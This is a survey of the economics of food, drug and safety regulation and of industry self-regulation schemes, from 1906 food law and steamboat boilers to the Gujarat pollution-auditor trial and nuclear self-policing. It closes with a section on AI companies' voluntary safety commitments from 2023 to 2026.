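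In the whiskey trade, "straight" distillers aged their spirit in barrels. Rectifiers bought cheap neutral spirit and either flavoured and coloured it to resemble aged whiskey or blended it with straight whiskey. They supplied between 50 and 90 per cent of the market, according to Scheck's *Essays on the Political Economy of Regulation* (2024). Wiley sided with the straight distillers. As the 1906 law came into force, he ruled that only straight whiskey could be called "whiskey". President Taft overruled him in 1909 and allowed rectifiers to sell "blended whiskey".

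The official reason for acting against rectifiers was that they used poisons. Scheck and the economist Daniel Smith searched old newspapers for chemical tests of whiskey done between 1850 and 1906 and found 25, covering more than 4,000 samples. They distrusted the most alarming results, which came from two chemists with ties to the temperance movement. One, Hiram Cox, had reported poison in 1,679 of 2,279 liquors. The other tests recorded few poisons, and Scheck concludes that rectifiers seldom used ingredients they knew to be dangerous.

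This is probably right about most whiskey, but the counts are incomplete. A Pennsylvania official who tested over 1,000 samples said only that "some" contained poison. In 1904 New York's health board found wood alcohol, which can blind or kill, in 11 of 16 samples, though it may have chosen suspicious ones. Scheck also argues that people would have stopped buying spirits if the harm had been widespread, and they didn't. That is weak evidence, because Manchester drinkers kept buying beer with arsenic in it.

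Rectified whiskey could be harmless and still defraud a customer who paid for aged whiskey and got coloured spirit. Taft's label dealt with that while letting most of the trade keep the word "whiskey". Wiley's stricter rule is much harder to explain as consumer protection.

### Big business or an ambitious official

Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that large national food companies wanted federal regulation to disadvantage small local firms. He similarly thought the Chicago packers wanted the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 to help their exports. Barkan (1985), in *Industry invites regulation*, agrees that most industries had planned for regulation and hoped it would help them compete in weak markets at home and abroad. But she also credits consumers and scientists, whose support combined with industry's only in 1906, after 27 years of failed proposals.

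Large companies also had a more innocent reason to want a federal law. A Chicago wholesaler told the Senate that state food laws differed so much that he needed a lawyer for each state. A single national rule would save his firm money, and some of the savings might reach his customers.

Producers kept blocking one another, which delayed a law and suggests that large firms did not simply control Congress. In 1892 hog and corn farmers backed a bill against lard mixed with cottonseed oil. It passed the Senate but failed in the House because cottonseed producers opposed it. Makers of two rival kinds of baking powder each called the other's product dangerous, and by 1900 no wording could satisfy both.

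Coppin and High give Wiley the central role. Working largely from his correspondence, they show that he quietly allied with firms that would gain from the law, including the straight distillers, and later enforced it selectively. They also argue that he wanted the law so he could build up his own bureau.

Wiley's letters are good evidence of who his allies were, but they don't show that he cared only about power. He kept opposing benzoate until his death in 1930, 18 years after he had left the Bureau and had no agency to build. His allies also couldn't count on him for long, because in 1907 the Secretary of Agriculture set up a three-man board to review the Bureau's decisions, and the other two members could outvote him.

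### Two votes in the Senate

Law and Libecap tested these explanations against the only two useful Senate roll calls they could find. In March 1903, 32 per cent of senators voted to take up a pure food bill, and in February 1906, 71 per cent voted for the bill that became law. The researchers compared each senator's vote with the industries and reform groups in his state, allowing for his party and general ideology.

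| In the senator's state | Vote in 1903 | Vote in 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| More patent medicine production | Less likely to vote yes | No clear difference |
| Blended whiskey production | Less likely | No clear difference |
| Straight whiskey production | More likely | More likely |
| More doctors per person | No clear difference | More likely (weak evidence) |
| More dues paid to the Women's Christian Temperance Union | No clear difference | More likely |
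| Large food manufacturers | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In both years, a senator from a straight-whiskey state was about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Large food manufacturers made no clear difference to how senators voted, which is some evidence against Kolko's view.

Law and Libecap think journalists broke the deadlock between the two votes. In late 1905 Samuel Hopkins Adams published a series in the magazine *Collier's* about the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines. Women's groups and other readers sent Congress petitions, and opposing the bill became politically damaging.

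This story is plausible, but the voting data support it less firmly than they seem to. The estimated effect of patent medicine production went from –0.73 in 1903 (standard error 0.31) to –0.20 in 1906 (standard error 0.22). Only the 1903 estimate was statistically significant, but a shift of this size could easily be chance. So could the change in the estimate for temperance dues. Only four states count as straight-whiskey states and three as blended, so anything else those states had in common could also explain how their senators voted.

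Only four senators voted against the 1906 bill, so nearly all of the 29 per cent who did not vote yes must have been absent or abstained. The 1906 results may therefore partly reflect which senators turned up.

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about the Chicago meatpacking plants, can't have had much to do with this vote either. It had run as a serial in 1905, but the book came out a few days after the Senate voted. It may have mattered more in the House, which *The Pure Food Bill* (1906) reports passed the bill only in late June. *Part I*, the FDA's short history of the law, describes the conditions in Sinclair's novel as the final force behind the law.

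### Honest sellers also gain

Honest producers gain when a law exposes cheats, so producers' support for a law is not enough to show capture. Suppose real strawberry jam costs 20 cents a jar to make and imitation jam costs 12. If shoppers can't tell them apart, they may refuse to pay more than 15 cents for either, which would drive the maker of real jam out of business. With honest labels, some shoppers pay 22 cents for the real jam and others buy the imitation for 13. The maker of real jam profits, both groups of shoppers are better off, and only producers who passed off imitation jam as real lose.

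A tax on correctly labelled imitation jam would also please the maker of real jam, but shoppers who wanted the cheaper product would have to pay more. A law that helps producers by requiring accurate labels is therefore much easier to defend than one that helps them by making a rival product more expensive.

Law (2003), in *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation*, used state data on food prices and consumption to test whether state food laws were a response to an information problem or an attempt to shut out new substitutes. The laws generally required sellers to disclose mixtures and impurities, and the evidence fitted the information explanation better. States with more makers of traditional foods and more concerned consumers were also more likely to pass such laws. This correlation alone couldn't settle the question, because both groups would want accurate labels but traditional producers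 would also have welcomed protection from competition. Many of the laws went unenforced, so their effects on prices were probably small and hard to detect.

### Enforcement on a small budget

The federal government spent very little enforcing the 1906 law. Congress provided $685,460 in 1909 and about $1.3 million in 1931, according to Hayes and Ruff's *The Administration of the Federal Food and Drugs Act*. The regulated industries produced an estimated $10 billion to $20 billion of goods a year in the 1930s, so the government was spending about one cent for every $100 of goods. Officials estimated that testing every interstate shipment of flour and butter would have used up the whole budget.

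Prosecution was also slow. Inspectors had to prove that each product had crossed a state line, and at least six officials reviewed a case before it reached court. If a food contained an added poison, the government had to show that the poison might injure health. An FDA official complained in *Technical Problems in Food and Drug Law Enforcement* that the manufacturer should instead have had to show that it would not.

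Officials therefore concentrated each year on a few widely used products. They usually warned a reputable firm before taking it to court, and often showed it how to comply. *How do Regulators Regulate?* (Law, 2006) argues that the agency had limited ability to deter firms through the courts and got better results by helping them. Government scientists showed manufacturers how to reduce spoilage in canned food and worked with them on poultry and food colourings. They also certified quality. From 1934, Gulf coast shrimp packed under FDA supervision carried a label that said so.

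Law and Libecap note that this worked only where the industry also stood to gain. For example, a canner who learned to prevent spoilage lost fewer cans and fewer customers. This is good evidence that some firms made bad food through ignorance and would improve it voluntarily once shown how. It is less clear that advice alone would have been enough, since the agency giving it could also seize their goods. These studies also describe better products but don't count illnesses prevented.

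The straight distillers and the makers of preservative-free food did not keep the advantage they had hoped to get from Wiley. His successors were mostly professional officials with weaker ties to industry. But producers could still get their way by appealing to the regulators' superiors. Food makers had long wanted to use corn sugar without declaring it, and bills to permit this had repeatedly failed in Congress. In 1930 the head of the FDA opposed another bill, which would have allowed undeclared corn sugar in jams. That December the Secretary of Agriculture announced that manufacturers could leave corn sugar off the labels of most foods. Hayes and Ruff thought the reasons would probably never become public. The Secretary's decision looks more like a favour to producers than anything in the 1906 law's general ban on false labels does.

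### How patent medicines survived

The public anger of 1905 was largely about patent medicines, and the law failed most clearly there. Makers had to list certain dangerous ingredients, but they could still promise cures.

In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), which concerned a supposed cancer treatment, the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on misbranding did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned "false and fraudulent" claims. Because of the word "and", prosecutors had to prove both that the claim was untrue and that the seller meant to deceive people. Britain had dropped a similar requirement for ordinary food cases in 1875.

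A seller could honestly believe that a useless medicine worked, or claim to. Suppose 1,000 people take a worthless cold remedy and 950 recover within two weeks, as they would have anyway. If one in 20 of those 950 writes to thank the maker, he will have about 47 letters to show a jury. The government lost its case against Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy, because it could not prove that the maker intended fraud. It lost other cases against similarly bad products, although drug seizures increased in the 1920s and 1930s, according to the FDA's history. Many patent medicine firms were also small and could disappear before a case ended.

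The bill to replace the 1906 law, introduced in 1933, met strong opposition from the drug trade. Cavers, who helped draft the bill and admits to being biased, describes the five-year fight in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Newspapers earned a great deal from medicine advertisements, and most ignored the bill. Cavers could find only one front-page mention in *The New York Times*, about a disturbance in the Senate gallery. Some better firms would have gained from higher standards, but they were more concerned about the extra burdens.

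Cavers thought the trade chose not to kill the bill outright because customers might conclude that the firms had something to hide. Concern for their reputation therefore restrained these firms, but mostly by making them prefer a weak law to no law. The elixir deaths of 1937 ended the deadlock.

### What drug approval cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of drug approval comes from Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 law, which made manufacturers prove that a new drug worked. He used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the law. He predicted roughly 40 a year, but only about 16 appeared. After allowing for the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, he estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

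Peter Temin objected that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962. If so, a forecast for the 1960s based on the productive 1950s could be too high. Still, Law cites several comparisons in which new medicines reached European patients before American ones. One critic, Dale Gieringer, estimated in 1985 that this delay had killed far more people than the FDA's extra caution had saved.

The 1938 safety review was in force during both periods Peltzman compared, so his result provides little evidence about whether that milder rule was worth having.

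Thalidomide, the drug whose effects on unborn babies in Europe prompted the 1962 law, was kept off the American market by a safety review. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, held up its approval because she was worried about nerve damage. Her demand for more evidence delayed the drug long enough for doctors elsewhere to discover that it caused birth defects, a worse danger that she hadn't known about. Critics have argued that the FDA therefore deserves less credit, but the case also shows that a review can protect people from dangers the reviewer doesn't suspect.

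Large drug companies usually get their products approved faster than small ones, which could be another sign of capture. Mary Olson and Daniel Carpenter found that the disease being treated, the firm's number of applications and pressure from patient groups also affected approval speed. A regulator trying to protect its reputation for safety might favour large firms without being under their control.

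More recently, researchers have studied how fast and how strict approval should be. From 1992 manufacturers paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals sped up. Olson found in 2002 that faster approval had led to more adverse reactions. But Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that it had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe.

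In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how much risk regulators should accept of approving a useless drug. The usual limit in a clinical trial is 2.5 per cent. They put the best limit for pancreatic cancer at about 25 per cent, because the disease kills most patients and had few treatments, so rejecting a useful drug does great harm. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, they put it at a little over 1 per cent. By these figures, the FDA's standard was too strict for some diseases and slightly too lax for others.

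## Studies of industry self-regulation and private inspection

Doctors, insurers and manufacturers have run their own safety schemes for more than a century, either in place of a law or alongside one. A few kept good enough records for researchers to compare participating firms with others, or accidents before and after a change in the rules. Private inspection seems to have worked best where the inspector did not depend on the firm and a bad report had consequences for the firm. The schemes often achieved little where firms graded themselves or hired their own auditors.

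### The American Medical Association's drug council

In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to decide which medicines could advertise in its journal. Morris Fishbein, a later editor of the journal, describes the system in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection*. The council accepted only products of known composition and established merit. Its laboratory checked whether they contained what their makers claimed, and every year the council published a book of accepted products. Makers paid nothing for the examination and could print the council's acceptance on their labels. FDLI Update (2005) shows a bottle of Maltine labeled this way.

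The council was private, but the government helped it. Chemists from the Bureau of Chemistry did its analyses until it had its own laboratory, and the Bureau had a representative on the council.

Its main power was to refuse advertisements. This mattered to companies that sold through doctors, who read the journal, but hardly affected the makers of patent medicines, who advertised to the public in newspapers. A separate bureau of the association investigated those medicines and published their ingredients, but Fishbein says it aimed to educate the public rather than prosecute anyone.

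The association lost money by turning away advertisers, which made its approval more believable. But the journal's income also paid for the council's work. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes* draws on the historian Peter Swenson, who found that drug advertising paid a growing share of the association's expenses after 1924. Over the same years, Fishbein grew closer to drug company executives. By the 1930s the council had more to lose by offending a large advertiser, though this doesn't show that it accepted bad drugs.

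The council responded quickly to the elixir deaths of 1937. ACSH reports that Fishbein stopped the presses to get a full account into the journal's next issue. But the council had no power to stop sales or make druggists hand over their bottles.

*The Sensible Alternative* cites the association's programme as a precedent for voluntary drug approval. It also notes that the 1906 law adopted privately written drug manuals as the official standards of purity. The manuals are a good example of private expertise but a weaker argument for doing without the government, because the law let officials seize drugs that fell short of those standards.

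### Steamboat boilers

The first federal safety rules in the United States covered steamboats. Their boilers usually burst at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, but the crew kept the fire going to save time. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance people travelled. These are five-year averages of their yearly rates:

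| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 4.4 | 23.8 |
| 1833–37 | 2.3 | 22.1 |
| 1839–43 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| 1848–52 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| 1853–57 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838. Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the law once they allowed for the existing decline in explosions. Explosions fell by more than half after the law passed, but they had already fallen by about half in the previous decade, with no law in place.

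The way the law organised inspection may explain this. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, but their only pay for the job was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection. The law did not specify what they should look for. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could miss a weak boiler plate. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, which should have helped victims sue, but few did, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

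The 1852 law replaced this system for passenger boats with inspectors paid by the government. Once a year, they had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level, so that a weak boiler would fail during the test rather than on the river. They could order repairs at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Western boat owners had asked for government-paid inspection, but owners on the east coast tended to oppose the law.

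Explosions then fell well below the earlier trend. From 1853 to 1860, the rates added up to about 63 per cent less than Langlois and colleagues projected from the years before the law. The gap narrowed from 77 per cent in 1853 to 42 per cent in 1860. If the projection is right, the law probably brought some improvements sooner than they would otherwise have come, and many people travelled more safely in the meantime.

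Better equipment may explain some of the drop. Shortly before 1852, owners widely adopted the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked. Scientists at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had worked out much of the physics in the 1830s with federal money, but the institute printed only 500 separate copies of their report. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. As a check, Langlois and colleagues tested 1848 and 1850 as false dates for the law and found no significant drop at either. This supports the view that the law mattered, but an improvement that spread quickly around 1852 would produce much the same result.

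The encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852* says that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law. Langlois and colleagues' rates imply only about 390 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1851 and 1852, so either many of the 700 died elsewhere or the number is too high. Officials could also choose the wrong equipment. The Treasury promoted the Evans safety guard, the subject of Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008).

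#### Insurers who inspected boilers

In 1865 the steamboat Sultana blew up on the Mississippi and killed well over 1,000 people. Design World blames a lack of uniform rules for boilers, although the 1852 law already covered passenger boats like the Sultana. In 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling insurance together with inspections, mainly for boilers on land.

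An insurer has a good reason to inspect boilers honestly, because it pays if one bursts. An inspector paid by the owner can lose business by being strict. But owners who bought insurance with inspection were probably more careful to begin with, so a low rate of explosions among insured boilers would not prove that the inspections prevented any. Owners could also avoid inspection by going without insurance.

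### Canned olives and botulism

The botulism germ is common in soil and usually harmless, but in an underheated sealed can it can grow and produce one of the deadliest poisons known. In 1919 and early 1920, canned black olives from California killed people in several other states. The California Department of Public Health's *Significance & History of the Cannery Inspection Program* gives 17 deaths for 1919, although its figures for Ohio, Montana and Michigan add up to 19. Smithsonian Magazine reports 18 deaths over the two years in Ohio, Michigan and New York.

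Canners could see that the deaths threatened all of them, since customers who read about poisoned olives might stop buying canned food altogether. Their trade associations paid for research by scientists from Stanford, the University of California and the US Public Health Service into how the germ grew and how much heat would kill it. Canners who wanted to be careful had almost nowhere to learn how until the National Canners Association published the results in a bulletin called "What Every Canner Should Know".

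Knowing how to make canned food safe was not enough to prevent deaths. According to Food Safety News' *Canned ripe California olives spread botulism in 1919*, the California State Board of Health required olive canners in August 1920 to heat the sealed cans to 240 degrees Fahrenheit for 40 minutes. About 20 people died from California spinach in 1920 and 1921, so the Board made a rule for spinach too. It had only a small staff to enforce the rules, and in 1924 California olives killed another eight people.

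The industry then helped the Board write the Cannery Inspection Act of 1925, which made inspection compulsory. Canners paid for inspection through fees to a state fund, but the state hired the inspectors, so a canner could not choose a lenient one. Inspectors could hold back improperly treated cans, and operators of sterilising equipment had to show that they were competent.

Botulism from commercially canned American food became rare after this. California's health department gives no before-and-after figures for commercial cans, and its count of 851 botulism deaths in North America between 1899 and 1949 does not separate commercial from home canning. Better research would have helped even without inspectors. Still, eight people died after the heating rules took effect, which suggests that somebody had to check that canners followed them.

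Canners had better reasons to cooperate than most other firms in this history. Botulism kills quickly and has unusual symptoms, so investigators could trace it to a brand within days, and the remedy was cheap. By 1925, according to Food Safety News, the National Canners Association even favoured federal inspection.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies found that the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to join.

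The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies and reducing waste. The codes required firms to set targets but did not specify them. Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of the first large study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

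#### Pollution

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They took the emissions that plants must report to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size making similar products.

The programme attracted firms that polluted more than their competitors. A dirty firm might join because it most needs the advice or because membership makes it look clean, and the data can't be used to tell these motives apart. After 1990, the average non-member cut its emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while the average member cut its emissions only about 2 points a year faster.

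King and Lenox qualified this result. When they compared the same firms before and after they joined or left, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though few firms did either. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start. There is good evidence that membership did not make firms cut pollution faster, but weaker evidence that it made them cut it more slowly.

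The association replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox agreed that the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, which he attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for the fact that members had chosen to join. This required a factor that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly change pollution at the plant being studied. One such factor was conditions at the firm's other plants. For example, if local pressure makes Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana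 plant also becomes a member's plant, even though conditions in Louisiana have not changed.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset about four years of that decline.

The method can mislead when one of a company's plants affects another. If Dow moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana, the Louisiana plant would get dirtier for a reason unrelated to the programme. But if Dow's engineers copied improvements from one plant to the other, the method would make the programme look better than it was. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no difference in most tests and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in a few, so the size of the increase is quite uncertain. Neither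 version found that members reduced pollution more than other firms did.

#### Accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

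The estimated 69 per cent reduction in accidents is probably too large. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members had 1.6 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.1 for non-members. The model's estimate implies that members would otherwise have had 4.3, nearly four times the non-members' rate. Members did tend to run larger and more hazardous plants, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The main result was also significant only at the 10 per cent level, and there was no clear effect on fatal accidents. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants of non-members, they found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. That would be a reduction of roughly 30 per cent, which is more plausible and still worthwhile.

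They think the programme worked better for accidents because accidents are expensive for the company itself. An explosion destroys equipment and raises insurance costs, and managers can often prevent one by paying more attention. Reducing pollution may require new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the plant. A voluntary scheme can remind a firm of its own interests, but it is less useful when safety costs the firm money and mainly benefits other people.

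From 2005 the association required members to be certified by an outside auditor. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants belonging to members and non-members before and after this change. They found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, but outside certification clearly did not reduce accidents dramatically.

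Responsible Care may have done more for the chemical industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how much one chemical firm's accident hurt other firms. This harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the programme began. This reduction helped careful members but also weakened their reason to police careless ones.

### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

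The best evidence on private inspection comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that randomly assigned plants to a new auditing system. The existing system, which a court had imposed in 1996, required factories likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. In principle, the regulator could bar an auditor who lied and close a factory that polluted too much.

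Everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, while factories paid an average of about 24,000. At that average fee, an auditor who did the job properly would have lost about 16,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently saved money by skipping some of the measurements.

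Duflo and colleagues divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
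- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges check some factories audited under the old system. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 93 per cent of readings met the legal limit, but the colleges found only 41 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would not attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 44 per cent of the true readings broke the limit, and the auditors reported about two-thirds of these as compliant.

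Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that a shortage of honest people was not the old system's main problem. Some cheating continued, since auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

Average pollution at the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had good reason to worry about honest reports, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity at about 10 per cent of the factories.

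The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because the researchers introduced them together. Auditors could still have invented numbers or taken bribes if they had been assigned at random but nobody had repeated their measurements. Repeating the measurements without random assignment would have left them trying to please the next customer.

More inspection did not have the same effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) describes a second experiment, in which retired officials helped raise the number of government inspections from about two to four a year. The regulator cited more factories for violations, but the preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues think this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. According to 3ie, which funded part of the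 trial, the regulator later began to change its rules to make auditors independent.

### The Peanut Corporation of America

The case of the Peanut Corporation of America shows how many people a bad audit can hurt. The company made peanut butter and paste in Blakely, Georgia, and sold them to other firms, which used them in crackers, biscuits and ice cream. Some of these customers wanted proof that the factory was clean, so the company hired AIB International, a private auditing firm. AIB announced its visit in advance and in 2008 rated the factory "superior".

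Salmonella from the company's peanuts made at least 714 people ill in 46 states in 2008 and 2009, and may have contributed to nine deaths. The true number of illnesses was certainly higher, because most people with salmonella never have a laboratory test. Investigators found a leaking roof and signs of rodents. They also found that the company had shipped products even after its own tests detected salmonella in them, which happened about a dozen times in two years.

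The auditor had not seen those test results and had no power to demand them. His firm also depended on factories like this one for its income. Nestlé did better by sending its own inspectors to the company's plants in Georgia and Texas, and it rejected both. Nestlé would have had to pay for a recall if it had bought bad peanuts, so it had a reason to want the truth. Smaller buyers could not easily afford their own inspectors, and Kellogg, which could, relied on the AIB audit.

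Government inspection failed too. Georgia officials had visited the factory several times and reported only minor problems. They had not seen the test results either, and no law required the company to report them. In 2015 a judge sentenced the company's owner, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison, a far harsher penalty than any that followed the elixir. The threat of prison apparently did not deter him in 2008, perhaps because he did not expect anyone to trace an illness to an ingredient that his customers sold under their own names.

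### The nuclear operators' institute

Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. In 1979, a few months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' reactors, visit each plant about every two years, watch the crews work and grade the plant. The institute then gathers the companies' chief executives in private and tells them how their plants compare.

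The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every operator joined at about the same time and there were no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general difficulty with studying schemes in industries that have few firms. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, either of which could have reduced shutdowns.

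King and Lenox, drawing on the work of Joseph Rees, point out that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them, both of which helped it regulate itself. A company that spent more on safety was therefore unlikely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. With little to fear from one another, the companies could also share what they had learned.

Reactor owners also had much to fear from one another's accidents. Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Another meltdown might have led the government to close every reactor in the country. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute to the bill if a large accident uses up the damaged plant's own insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade costs an owner money even without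 an accident.

INPO's self-regulation was backed by the threat of action from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a reactor and which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave its findings to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years before the Commission closed the plant in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. Pressure from other companies was evidently not always enough, even though nuclear companies had strong reasons to apply it.

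The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The damage had developed over years, while both INPO and the Commission were visiting the plant.

INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which may make staff more willing to admit mistakes but also means the public has to trust the institute or the Commission. In an industry without a strong regulator, the same secrecy would leave outsiders unable to tell a good scheme from a bad one.

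### What separated the schemes that worked

| Scheme | Who chose and paid the inspector | What a firm risked by failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 law | Judges chose, owners paid | Little in practice | No measurable effect |
| Steamboats, 1852 law | Government | Orders to repair or stop | Explosions well below trend |
| California canneries, 1925 | State chose, canners paid into a fund | Loss of the batch | Few later outbreaks |
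| Responsible Care before 2005 | Firms assessed themselves | Almost nothing | Pollution no better, accidents perhaps fewer |
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Closure, if the auditor told the truth | Most violations hidden |
| Gujarat, new system | Assigned at random, paid from a central fund | Closure | Far fewer false reports, less pollution |
| Peanut Corporation | Factory | Loss of customers | 714 known illnesses |
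| INPO | Other operators, through the institute | Higher premiums, shame, closure | Fewer shutdowns, but no comparison group |

Inspection can work when an industry pays for it, as it did for California's canners and does for nuclear operators. It becomes unreliable when an inspector's income depends on pleasing the firm he inspects. Judges chose the steamboat inspectors of 1838, but the inspectors depended on fees from the boat owners, and the inspections were poor.

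Someone also has to act on honest inspection reports. The Gujarat factories cleaned up because an accurate report could get their electricity cut off. The same reports might have changed very little if they had gone to a trade association that never expelled anybody. An insurer or a large buyer such as Nestlé can penalize a firm without help from the state, but only if the firm needs the insurance or the buyer's business.

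Inspectors must also be able to find the danger. A reactor operator inspecting another plant can recognize a careless control room. The peanut auditor needed laboratory results that he never saw, and the steamboat inspectors of 1838 needed to do a pressure test that nobody had told them to do. In California, scientists had to learn how much heat killed the germ before inspectors could check anything useful.

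The successful schemes usually had several of these features at once, so it is hard to say which matters most. The industries also differ in more ways than there are schemes to compare. Gujarat is the only case with random assignment, and even there the reforms were introduced together. Researchers also study famous successes and disasters more than ordinary schemes.

A good self-regulation scheme can still fail to reach the firms that most need it. The doctors who certified milk and the American Medical Association's council could check only the producers who came to them. INPO covers every American reactor, but that is easier when there are only a few dozen operators and the government licenses all of them.

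## What AI companies promised and what they did, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a current case of self-regulation. Since 2023 they have made safety promises to the Biden White House, to an international summit in Seoul and to President Trump. They have also written their own rules on when a model is too dangerous to release. The largest developers did much of what they promised in 2023, or at least published evidence of it. But four of them later weakened what could have been their most expensive promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

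These are the main promises:

| Date | Promise | Who made it | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to July 2024 | White House commitments | 16 companies | Test models for dangers, protect them from theft, label AI-made content, report on safety |
| From 2023 | Company safety frameworks | 12 companies | Test for particular dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model has them |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework, and don't build or release a model whose risks the company can't keep within its limits |
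| September 2026 | Accord with President Trump | 6 companies | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight |

These promises were not legally binding, but California and the European Union have since attached some legal duties to the safety frameworks.

### Scores for the 2023 commitments

The 2023 promises are the best studied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed. The eight commitments included red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it could do, and guarding the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

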